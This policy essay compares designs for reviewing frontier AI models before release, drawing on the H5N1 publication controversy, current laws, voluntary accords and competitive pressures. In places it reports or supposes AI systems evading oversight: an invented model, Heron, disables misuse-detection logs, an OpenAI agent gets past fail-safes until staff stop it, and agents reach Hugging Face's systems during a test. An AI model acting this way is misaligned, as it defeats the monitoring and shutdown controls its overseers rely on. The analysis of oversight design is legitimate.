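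Members spent hundreds of hours on the papers in closed meetings. In December 2011 they unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The health department agreed and said the government was working on a way to give those details to people with a legitimate need. In a January 2012 article, which the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints, the members described the risk to the public as "of unusually high magnitude" and acknowledged that their recommendation was unprecedented in the life sciences.

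### The moratorium and the WHO meeting

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day halt to experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals. They later extended the halt to about a year. The journals also delayed publishing the two papers, though for less time. A board with no power over anyone therefore obtained a delay of several months, much as Madison hoped a small body would.

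In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including some directly involved in the research and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and shortened versions of the papers under tight security and preferred full publication. They thought nobody could quickly build a system to share the details with laboratories around the world while keeping them secret. Some added that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the shortened versions left out, because the methods were not new.

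The Geneva group wanted the moratorium to continue and asked for a safety review and a public explanation of the research before the papers came out. Its purpose was to find practical ways to handle the papers and the viruses, whereas the board had asked whether the risk of misuse outweighed the benefits.

### The vote in March 2012

Kawaoka and Fouchier revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. Members questioned both researchers, saw unpublished data on the virus's spread in nature and heard a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

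NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority concluded that the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the papers would not soon help an attacker. They also thought the data could improve monitoring of wild strains, and worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding health information.

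The six dissenters concluded from Fouchier's revised paper that his viruses did appear to have both properties. They also doubted the benefits, since wild viruses might evolve differently and the existing monitoring system could not detect a highly transmissible strain in time. They had no such objection to Kawaoka's paper, because his team had worked with less virulent strains.

The health secretary and the NIH's director, Francis Collins, accepted the board's recommendation in April. The Dutch government had invoked European export-control law, so Fouchier needed a licence to send his paper abroad, and he received one. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

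No attack based on either paper is publicly known, but this does not show that the majority was right. The dissenters feared a rare event, and even if they had judged the risk correctly, it might well not happen in fourteen years.

### What changed the verdict

The official explanation is that the board's members had better information. Kawaoka agreed. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, he thought the members now better understood what the work meant for public health.

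Ken Berns, a geneticist on the board, gave a blunter reason in *One Study, Two Paths*. "The truth is that they found out they couldn't make redaction work," he said, because no good international system existed for passing on the details and no agency would take on the job.

Losing that option could have changed the votes even if nobody's view of the danger had changed. Suppose two members score the benefit of full publication at 10, but one scores the harm at 6 and the other at 12. Cutting the details removes nine-tenths of the harm. It preserves 8 points of benefit if selected scientists can still get the details, but only 2 if nobody can. Benefit minus harm then comes to:

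| Option | Member who puts the harm at 6 | Member who puts the harm at 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | 4 | −2 |
| Cut the details, but share them with selected readers | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Cut the details and share them with nobody | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Both members vote to cut the details when all three options are available. Without the sharing system, one votes to publish and the other to withhold.

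The board's report supports Berns. Its members urged the government to build a secure way to share sensitive findings, because they expected that there would soon be research that only selected people should see. They would hardly have asked for this if they had come to think redaction was wrong in principle.

But the lack of a system for sharing the details selectively affected both papers equally, and the six dissenters still treated them differently, so the content mattered too. The most likely explanation is that the revisions made the papers look less dangerous to most members, and that without such a system, full publication was the only way to get the details to the scientists who needed them.

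### The complaint about the agenda

Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, thought NIH officials had steered the board. In a letter to the agency that leaked in April, he wrote that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", though he did not suggest a sinister motive. According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), he complained that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, and that the decision would affect them. He also complained that nobody from frontline monitoring of H5N1 tested the claim that publication would help, and called the security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard.

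CIDRAP News belongs to Osterholm's research centre, but it also reported the agency's reply in detail in *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). Amy Patterson, the NIH official he had written to, said that staff had sent members a draft agenda eight days before the meeting and could find no comments from him. She added that monitoring experts from the US Department of Agriculture and the WHO had attended, and that many members had told her the security briefing was thorough.

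Patterson's answer was weaker on the lack of a disinterested outside expert. She said the board's members were themselves experts the government had chosen for their impartiality. That may be true, but few of them could have known the relevant laboratory techniques as well as the researchers who wanted to publish.

The NIH had paid for the research and also organized the meeting at which the board reviewed it. The director of the NIH institute that had funded both studies took part in the debate as a non-voting member. Similarly, the FDA writes the questions for the panels that advise it on drugs, but it has not usually funded the drugs under review. The evidence does not show that anyone planned the result of the board's review.

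Ehrlich, who also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said Osterholm had made "very valid points". Two years later she proposed replacing the board with a presidential commission that had its own staff and budget and could call meetings and set its own agenda. Agencies would have only a limited part in discussing projects they had funded. She left open whether the commission's advice should bind the agencies, subject to appeal to a cabinet member or the National Security Council.

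She also thought secrecy had damaged the board. People who had not read the papers criticized its decisions, and members could not correct inaccurate leaks because they had sworn confidentiality. An AI panel with a confidential evidence file could have the same problem.

### Lessons for reviewing AI models

By the time the board saw the papers, the viruses were already in laboratory freezers and Fouchier had described his result at a conference. Members could influence only how much more became public. They wrote in March 2012 that reviewers should identify such risks early in a project, well before a manuscript is ready.

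A panel that first sees a frontier model just before its launch is also late. Staff may have used the model for months, and a thief could already have copied the weights. The panel could review the plan for a large training run and agree on which test results would stop it. But written warning signs are not enough, and someone must also be responsible for checking for them at fixed times. Ehrlich pointed out that the flu experiments clearly matched categories of concern in reports from 2004 and 2007.

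The board recommended selective sharing before anybody had built a system for it. Selective sharing is easier for AI developers because they can give chosen users access to a model on their own servers, whereas a scientist who receives a laboratory method can pass it on. Before a panel votes, it still needs to know who decides which users qualify, who checks them and who is responsible for misuse. If a developer wants to publish a model's weights, the panel faces nearly the same problem as the NSABB did.

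The risk was also worldwide, but all 22 board members who signed the January article worked in the United States. One of the two research teams was Dutch, and the countries with H5N1 in their poultry had the most immediate need for better monitoring. The WHO and the board disagreed partly about whose needs counted. The board heard the Dutch and Japanese governments' views at the March meeting. An AI panel in one country could also take evidence from others, preferably before its first verdict, when changing its mind would be less embarrassing.

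### US rules since 2012

The controversy led the government to move its review to the funding stage. In 2013 the health department required its own officials to review certain H5N1 proposals before the NIH or another of its agencies could fund them. The agency could not fund a proposal the officials refused, but it could still decline one they approved. One condition for approval was that the virus the research would create could also arise naturally.

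In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for some "gain-of-function" research, here experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing work that might create or strengthen a pandemic virus. A government-wide policy followed in May 2024. Epstein criticizes the 2024 policy for dropping the condition about natural evolution, and notes that, like the earlier rules, it did not cover privately funded research.

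President Trump's executive order of May 2025 suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work and called for a new policy. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, now prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. If it is uncertain whether a project meets the definition, a single independent body must review it and make a recommendation to the funding agency, ideally within 90 days.

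This body will have some powers that the NSABB lacked in 2011. It will see proposals before the work begins, report publicly each year and can audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is not covered. But the funding agencies will set it up, and its recommendations only "inform" their decisions, so it may not be as independent as Ehrlich wanted. The ban exempts most purely computational research, including the use of software to design new organisms, although a White House group will monitor how AI affects biology.

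Some scientists who favoured tighter rules still feared that the policy's vague wording would make it harder to tell which studies the government would fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Others warned in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The ban does not cover private research, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) noted in November that the government says it needs new legislation to stop all such work.

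NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave agencies 90 days to create the review body and 120 days to publish guidance, so the deadlines would fall in mid-October and mid-November. The policy itself allows 180 days for the guidance. It is unclear whether the agencies have done either. The 2025 suspension continues until they have done both, and a harmless project that officials flagged in spring 2025 could still be waiting for its first review.

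## Review bodies outside the developer

The new US policy on pathogen research relies partly on an independent review body. In 2026, companies, state governments and members of Congress proposed outside review for frontier models too. Most of their plans would require a developer to report on its models or let someone audit them, but very few would let an outsider block a model's release.

### Stanford's board for research access

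Liang, Bommasani and two colleagues at Stanford University proposed an early version of an outside review body in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, published in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. They thought developers should not each set their own release policy, because one careless release could hurt everyone and companies that did not share what they had learned would keep running into the same harms. They wanted a review board with members from companies, universities and civil society. Developers would have seats, but the researchers thought the public would not trust a board that developers dominated.

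A developer would announce which models outsiders could apply to study. A researcher would submit a two- to three-page proposal covering the aims, the access and computing budget needed, and a plan for managing the risks. At least three board members, one of them from the developer, would review it and could question the researcher. The board would then recommend approving, rejecting or deferring the request. The developer would make the final decision, but the wider community would learn if it overrode the board.

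The board would therefore have reviewed researchers more than models. The developer would not have submitted an evidence file, and the proposal explicitly excluded product launches. In 2022 outsiders could hardly study some of the largest models, because Google and DeepMind had published only papers about theirs. One scientist's request is also much easier to judge than a public release, and Liang and colleagues hoped that general norms would develop from many such cases.

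Nobody appears to have created the board. After ChatGPT came out, the debate moved to releases to millions of ordinary users, which the board would not have covered. One of the four researchers, the political theorist Rob Reich, advised California in 2026 on a much stronger plan.

### Voluntary arrangements

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. An internal team and then an external auditor would check that these controls work. An independent committee of the company's board would read both sets of findings and make sure management fixed any problems.

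The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review pointed out that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, does not require companies to publish the audits and does not specify what the board committee must do about a serious problem. The committee can hold a model back only if the company has given it that power. OpenAI and Anthropic already had board safety committees, so the main addition for them is the external auditor.

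The signers met officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "aim to" have the board committees meet by then. The committees will review compliance with the accord at those meetings, which is different from reviewing a model before launch.

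Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. It does not appear to have started work yet.

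The model for this authority is FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and firms generally must join it to sell securities to the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA. The AI companies have not announced any enforcement powers for their authority, and no law requires a developer to join. Expulsion would embarrass a developer, but it could keep selling its models.

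The companies had wanted federal oversight. A draft executive order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of the same reporting. The working group was still debating whether the authority should test models itself. Its list of possible scientific advisers included Paul Christiano, an OpenAI Foundation board member, and Beth Barnes, head of the evaluation non-profit METR. An authority that certifies auditors would presumably have to judge METR, so Barnes would need to stay out of that decision.

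A third voluntary arrangement puts outside evaluators inside the company. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised them "permanent, employee-level access" in a post. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow. In November, OpenAI named the first four organizations to take part.

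Embedded evaluators can spot problems early, but they have no vote on whether a model is released. They can warn management or the directors and, if that fails, publish their findings, so publication terms like Apollo Research's matter a great deal. Their access also lasts only as long as the company allows it.

In November, ten developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, joined six governments in a "Paris call" that commits them to allow some independent testing. Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

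### The laws in force

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. They must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. Under the Legislature's text, the attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations but cannot use the law to stop a launch.

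A California State Assembly analysis called the bill "very light-touch", and lawmakers dropped a plan to require independent audits from 2030. In *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues defend this approach as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. That argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now, because they also write that once-hypothetical risks have become documented.

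California also enacted SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). By 1 January 2028, the state must certify independent organizations that can test frontier models. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. The two laws establish who is qualified to check a model, but a developer apparently does not need a certified organization's approval before releasing one.

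New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has enacted SB 315. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that both laws share SB 53's central requirement that developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. Neither appears to create a panel or official who must approve a model. Hashim writes in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that some people are already discussing stronger state laws, with accredited auditors and mandatory outside evaluations.

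The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

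The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, but its alerts are advisory. A developer does not need the Commission's approval to launch a model, and the Commission does not appear to have ordered the withdrawal of a frontier model so far.

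### Bills with a power to block

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. If they found an imminent danger, they would have 72 hours to tell the department. If officials agreed, they would still have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

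The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that encouraged delusions in thousands of users would not qualify. The assessments are periodic, so a launch would not automatically trigger a review.

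The draft bars every other federal agency and official from suspending a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that critics thought this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic called the wording that would override some state laws "not precise enough" and agreed to rewrite it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the bill lets the government "block or deter dangerous deployments", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

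The case for involving a judge is reasonable. In June the Commerce Department suspended access to Fable 5 without giving Anthropic its evidence in writing. Under the draft, the department would have had to prove its case in court first, if the draft's limits also apply to export controls. That requirement would help prevent needless holds, but Anthropic would be the first company to benefit, and there may not be time for a hearing when an attack is imminent.

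The FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in the House of Representatives in July, has no such step. CFO Dive reports that the bill would let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict a model after making a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte.

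A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems that developers offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in, which prompted the bill, began during a test of an unreleased model.

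A shutdown order also requires a reliable way to shut the system down. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* mentions an OpenAI agent that got past several fail-safes until staff stopped it manually. In November, California's government published recommendations that would require developers to have verified shutdown procedures. The recommendations would also put developers under continuous review by licensed outside organizations, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

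Under the California plan, officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could challenge it in court afterwards, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The legislature, which returns on 7 December, would first have to pass these measures. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* notes that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

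Wiblin calls the plan much stronger than anything he has seen a government propose. But the American AI Security Act, a less famous federal bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, may be a stricter check on ordinary releases. It would create a release gate by requiring developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before launch or after a substantial change. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for capabilities useful in cyberattacks or in biological, chemical and radiological weapons.

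Under Gottheimer's proposal, the developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before launching. It could go ahead if the government missed the deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. President Trump's June order, by contrast, expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Wiblin thinks they do not yet have the votes to overcome a veto.

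### Calder's model under each design

Suppose Calder, the invented company from the first section, has no review panel of its own. On 10 May a long test shows Heron turning off the logs that Calder uses to spot misuse. Management thinks a quick patch is enough and plans to start selling Heron on 1 June. On 20 June criminals begin using it to break into hospitals' computers.

| Design | Status in early December 2026 | Who could stop Heron | When |
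|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's review board | Proposal from 2022 | Nobody, since it covers only research access | Never |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Calder's board, if its committee reacts to the audit | Before 1 June |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned | Unclear | Unclear |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary | Calder, after a warning from them | From 10 May |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Nobody, though the state may receive a report | Never |
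| EU AI Act | In force | European Commission, within the EU | Probably after 1 June |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Draft | A federal judge | Probably after 20 June |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Bill | Commerce Department | Probably after 20 June |
| American AI Security Act | Bill | NSA, through its recommendations | Before 1 June |
| California's November plan | Recommendations | State officials | Possibly from 10 May |

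SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't give officials the power to stop a launch. If Heron's tampering with the logs counts as such an incident, Calder must report it by 25 May, a week before the launch. Officials could then ask Calder to wait, but Calder could legally refuse.

The tampering would probably not meet the threshold in Anthropic's draft, because nobody could yet show that more than 50 deaths or injuries were imminent. After the hospital attacks began, an evaluator who recognized the danger on 20 June would have until 23 June to report it. If Commerce then took two days to prepare its case and the judge took five to decide, Heron would stay on sale until 30 June. Commerce could move faster under the FRONTIER Act, but that act also requires a finding of imminent danger.

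Under the NSA bill, the agency would review Heron much earlier. If Calder handed the model over on 10 May, the first review period would end on 9 June and an extension would run to 9 July, so Calder might miss its launch date even if nothing was wrong. The NSA could require Calder to protect the logs before release. But if the NSA ran out of time, the block on release would lapse automatically, and Calder could sell Heron with the same fault.

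### Who pays the reviewers, and who can do the work

Developers may capture the organizations that are supposed to check them. Anthropic's draft forbids payment that depends on the result, but an evaluator also wants to be hired again. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). One of those models came from the same family as a model involved in the attack.

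Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. There are also very few frontier developers, so an evaluator that earned equal fees from six of them would lose a sixth of its income if it upset one.

California's advisers recommend licensing auditors, revoking the licences of those who lose their independence, and considering whether the state should assign evaluators to companies. Assignment is the best of these ideas, because a developer could then pay for the work without choosing who does it. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, check each year whether the audit industry remains independent. Combining assignment with this annual check would be sensible, since a yearly report can reveal a loss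 of independence but does little to prevent it.

Even an honest evaluator needs skilled staff. Gottheimer says private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers, but some members of the planned standards authority's working group doubt that the Commerce Department's testing centre has enough resources either. The companies and the government are hiring from the same small group. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report, one has since moved to OpenAI, another to Anthropic, and a third to the California office that receives incident reports.

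This shortage is a good reason to review only the few most capable models and to let reviewers share test results. It is a weaker reason to leave the work to developers, because reviewers can also hire outside specialists. Waiting until 2028 to certify evaluators would be slow, so California could give provisional licences to organizations that have already done this kind of work.

### Delay, small developers and open models

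If the NSA took the possible 60 days, a company that released a covered model every four months would spend up to half its time waiting. Customers would also wait for useful improvements, including better defences against hackers. Reviewers could save time by starting during training, when embedded evaluators already have access, and then checking only the final changes before launch.

The automatic release after a missed deadline protects developers from indefinite delay. But review would be weakest in the months when the agency has the fewest staff, and a developer might submit its model then. A better rule would let the NSA ask a judge for a short extension if testing had found a specific danger.

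Outside review can also favour large companies that can afford the paperwork. 李 reports fears that the planned standards authority could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, who might have little say in its standards. The FRONTIER Act is meant to address this by basing duties on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

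Training cost and revenue are only a rough guide to a system's danger. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover a system only if its training cost more than $100 million in computing and its operator had earned at least $500 million from it the year before. A developer that gave away a very capable model might never earn that much. A new model would have no revenue from the year before, so the act might not cover it during its first months on sale. Testing capabilities would be fairer than counting revenue, and a public fund could pay for small developers' tests. Open models need to be tested before publication, since nobody can recall them afterwards.

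### Meta's case against a common body

Meta's objection is more basic. According to ETV Bharat, the company favors a decentralized approach in which no public or private body governs AI and each company is responsible for the safety of its own products. Nvidia's Huang similarly calls safety an engineering problem for companies to solve.

Making the developer solely responsible for reviewing its model has advantages. The company that trained a model usually understands it best, and it cannot blame an outside auditor when something goes wrong. Companies working separately may also use different tests and catch different faults. If one authority wrote the tests for every developer and left out long sessions, as Anthropic largely did in its 24-hour check, they could all miss the same behaviour.

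But a company's responsibility does not protect outsiders who never agreed to the risk. Hugging Face had no say in the tests that led OpenAI's agents to its systems. Courts can make a developer pay for damage afterwards, but no developer could cover the damage from a pandemic. A common minimum would still let Meta run extra tests, so most of the variety it values would remain.

Meta has already accepted some outside checking by signing the White House Accord, in which it promised to use an external auditor. Under the accord, however, Meta chooses the auditor and its own directors receive the findings.

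## How competition limits a release gate

If each developer alone is responsible for its models, as Meta wants, each also has to decide alone whether to delay a release. A developer that delays loses sales whatever its rivals do, but the public benefits much less from the delay if a rival releases an equally dangerous model a few weeks later.

### What a hold is worth when the lead is short

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the top score for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus beat it in February 2024. Since then the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The longest of these leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Epoch AI also found that since January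 2026 the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed models by four months on average.

A simple sum shows why this matters. Suppose Calder, the invented developer, holds its model Heron for D weeks, and a rival will release a comparably dangerous model in L weeks. Until then, each week of the hold averts harm worth h. After the rival's launch, criminals can use the rival's model, so further waiting averts nothing. Every week of the hold costs c in delayed benefits and lost sales, and the safeguards that Calder adds in the meantime have a lasting value of s. The net benefit of the hold is

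h × min(D, L) + s − c × D,

where min(D, L) is the smaller of the two numbers. With a hold of six weeks, a lead of four, h = 3 and c = 2, this comes to 12 + s − 12, which is just s. If Calder adds no safeguards, the hold breaks even. If it adds safeguards worth 5, the hold gains 5.

With the same h and c, and before counting any safeguards, other holds and leads give these results:

| Weeks until the rival's launch | 3-week hold | 6-week hold | 12-week hold |
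|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (already launched) | −6 | −12 | −24 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | −12 |
| 7 (the median lead) | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| 17 (about four months) | 3 | 6 | 12 |

When rivals already sell such a model, a developer benefits from a delay only if it uses the time to make a fix that outweighs the delay. A panel in a competitive market should therefore ask for specific fixes, as Calder's panel did with the logs, and be wary of holds that only postpone the release.

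The seven-week figure probably exaggerates how fast a hold loses its value. A rival's launch may help criminals very little if its model has good safeguards. The release of a comparable open model, which takes about four months on average, may matter more to them because anyone can remove its safeguards. Some harms don't depend on rivals. Holding back the flattering GPT-4o update would have protected ChatGPT's users no matter what other companies were offering.

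Nobody inside Calder knows L, though, because rivals keep their launch dates secret. A manager who wants to launch will tend to guess that the rival is close to launching. Reviewers should ask what evidence supports that guess, since an error of three weeks in L changes the value of the six-week hold from 0 to 6.

### Five gates instead of one

Suppose five companies can each build the same dangerous model. Each has its own release gate, which wrongly approves the model one time in ten, and the gates make their mistakes independently. The chance that all five gates block the model is 0.9^5, or about 59%. So at least one company releases the model about 41% of the time, even though each gate is 90% reliable. For N gates that each fail with probability p, the chance of a harmful release is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

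*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. In its model, everybody is unbiased and wants only the common good, but each person misjudges the value of a project by some random amount. If anyone can go ahead alone, the most optimistic person decides for everyone. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to do it in 1859.

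The curse is the opposite of the effect described by Condorcet's jury theorem, in which independent errors cancel out under a majority vote. When anyone can act alone, whoever has made the largest error in favour of acting decides for the whole group. If the five companies voted on the dangerous model and obeyed the majority, at least three would have to be wrong for it to be released, and the chance of release would fall to about 0.9%.

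Separate gates almost never make the opposite mistake of all holding back a safe model. If each one also wrongly holds a safe model one time in ten, all five will do so only once in 100,000 cases. Customers are unlikely to lose a useful capability because one developer was too strict, so each developer has good reason to be stricter than it would be if it were the only one. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, in a simple case where a typical error is 1 unit, two people who can each act alone should go ahead only when they estimate the benefit at more than 0.54 units. With four people, the threshold rises to 1 unit.

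The 41% figure is too high if companies make the same mistakes, which they often will if they use the same tests or evaluators. If all five gates always failed together, the chance of a harmful release would stay at 10%. But the calculation also leaves out that companies earn money by releasing models, so their errors are likely to lean towards approval.

A joint gate can also be too strict. If every member has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides, and the group holds back too many safe models. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution. Under a majority vote, neither the most optimistic nor the most pessimistic member decides alone.

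Bostrom and colleagues also admit that people who acted alone have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, when most of his colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply, emphasizes this point. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The objection is also weaker for AI models than for leaks. The public might never have read the papers without Ellsberg, but customers can usually buy something similar elsewhere if one company holds back a safe model.

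### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety rules both take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI's rules include a marginal-risk clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards when a rival has already released a comparably dangerous model.

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" this. It can then reduce its own safeguards, but only if it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

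The reasoning is sound but limited. A terrorist who can get full instructions from a rival's unprotected model gains little from OpenAI's, so strict safeguards at OpenAI would inconvenience honest users while protecting hardly anyone.

The word "meaningfully" is the weak point, because each company measures only its own contribution. Suppose unprotected models already cause 100 deaths a year, and five other developers could each loosen their safeguards and cause 4 more. Each could call its own 4% increase too small to matter, but together they would add 20 deaths a year. The promise to keep stronger safeguards than the rival also requires little if the rival has almost none.

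Rivals can also influence the decision through the review of safeguards. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are good enough. The conditions in section 4.3 don't apply to this instruction, so a rival's release could make OpenAI's reviewers more lenient without anyone formally invoking the clause. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, and it is unclear whether the clause will survive.

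Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, but it dropped the implied promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others pressed ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Semafor reported that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

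In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons besides competition: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the US government was prioritizing competitiveness, and one company could not meet the strictest security standards alone.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that could do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. It will wait for strong safety evidence if it clearly has a significant lead. It will also wait if its own protections fall short of its competitors' and it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. If leads are as short as Epoch's figures suggest, the first situation may seldom arise or last long. A single careless competitor would rule out the second. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's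 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) keeps an appendix on competitors.

OpenAI starts from strict safeguards and needs proof about a rival before it can loosen them, while Anthropic starts from more modest commitments and needs proof about its rivals before it must do more. Companies seldom know exactly how well their rivals protect a model, so in practice each may stay with its starting point. OpenAI's rule is better in this respect because its starting point is stricter.

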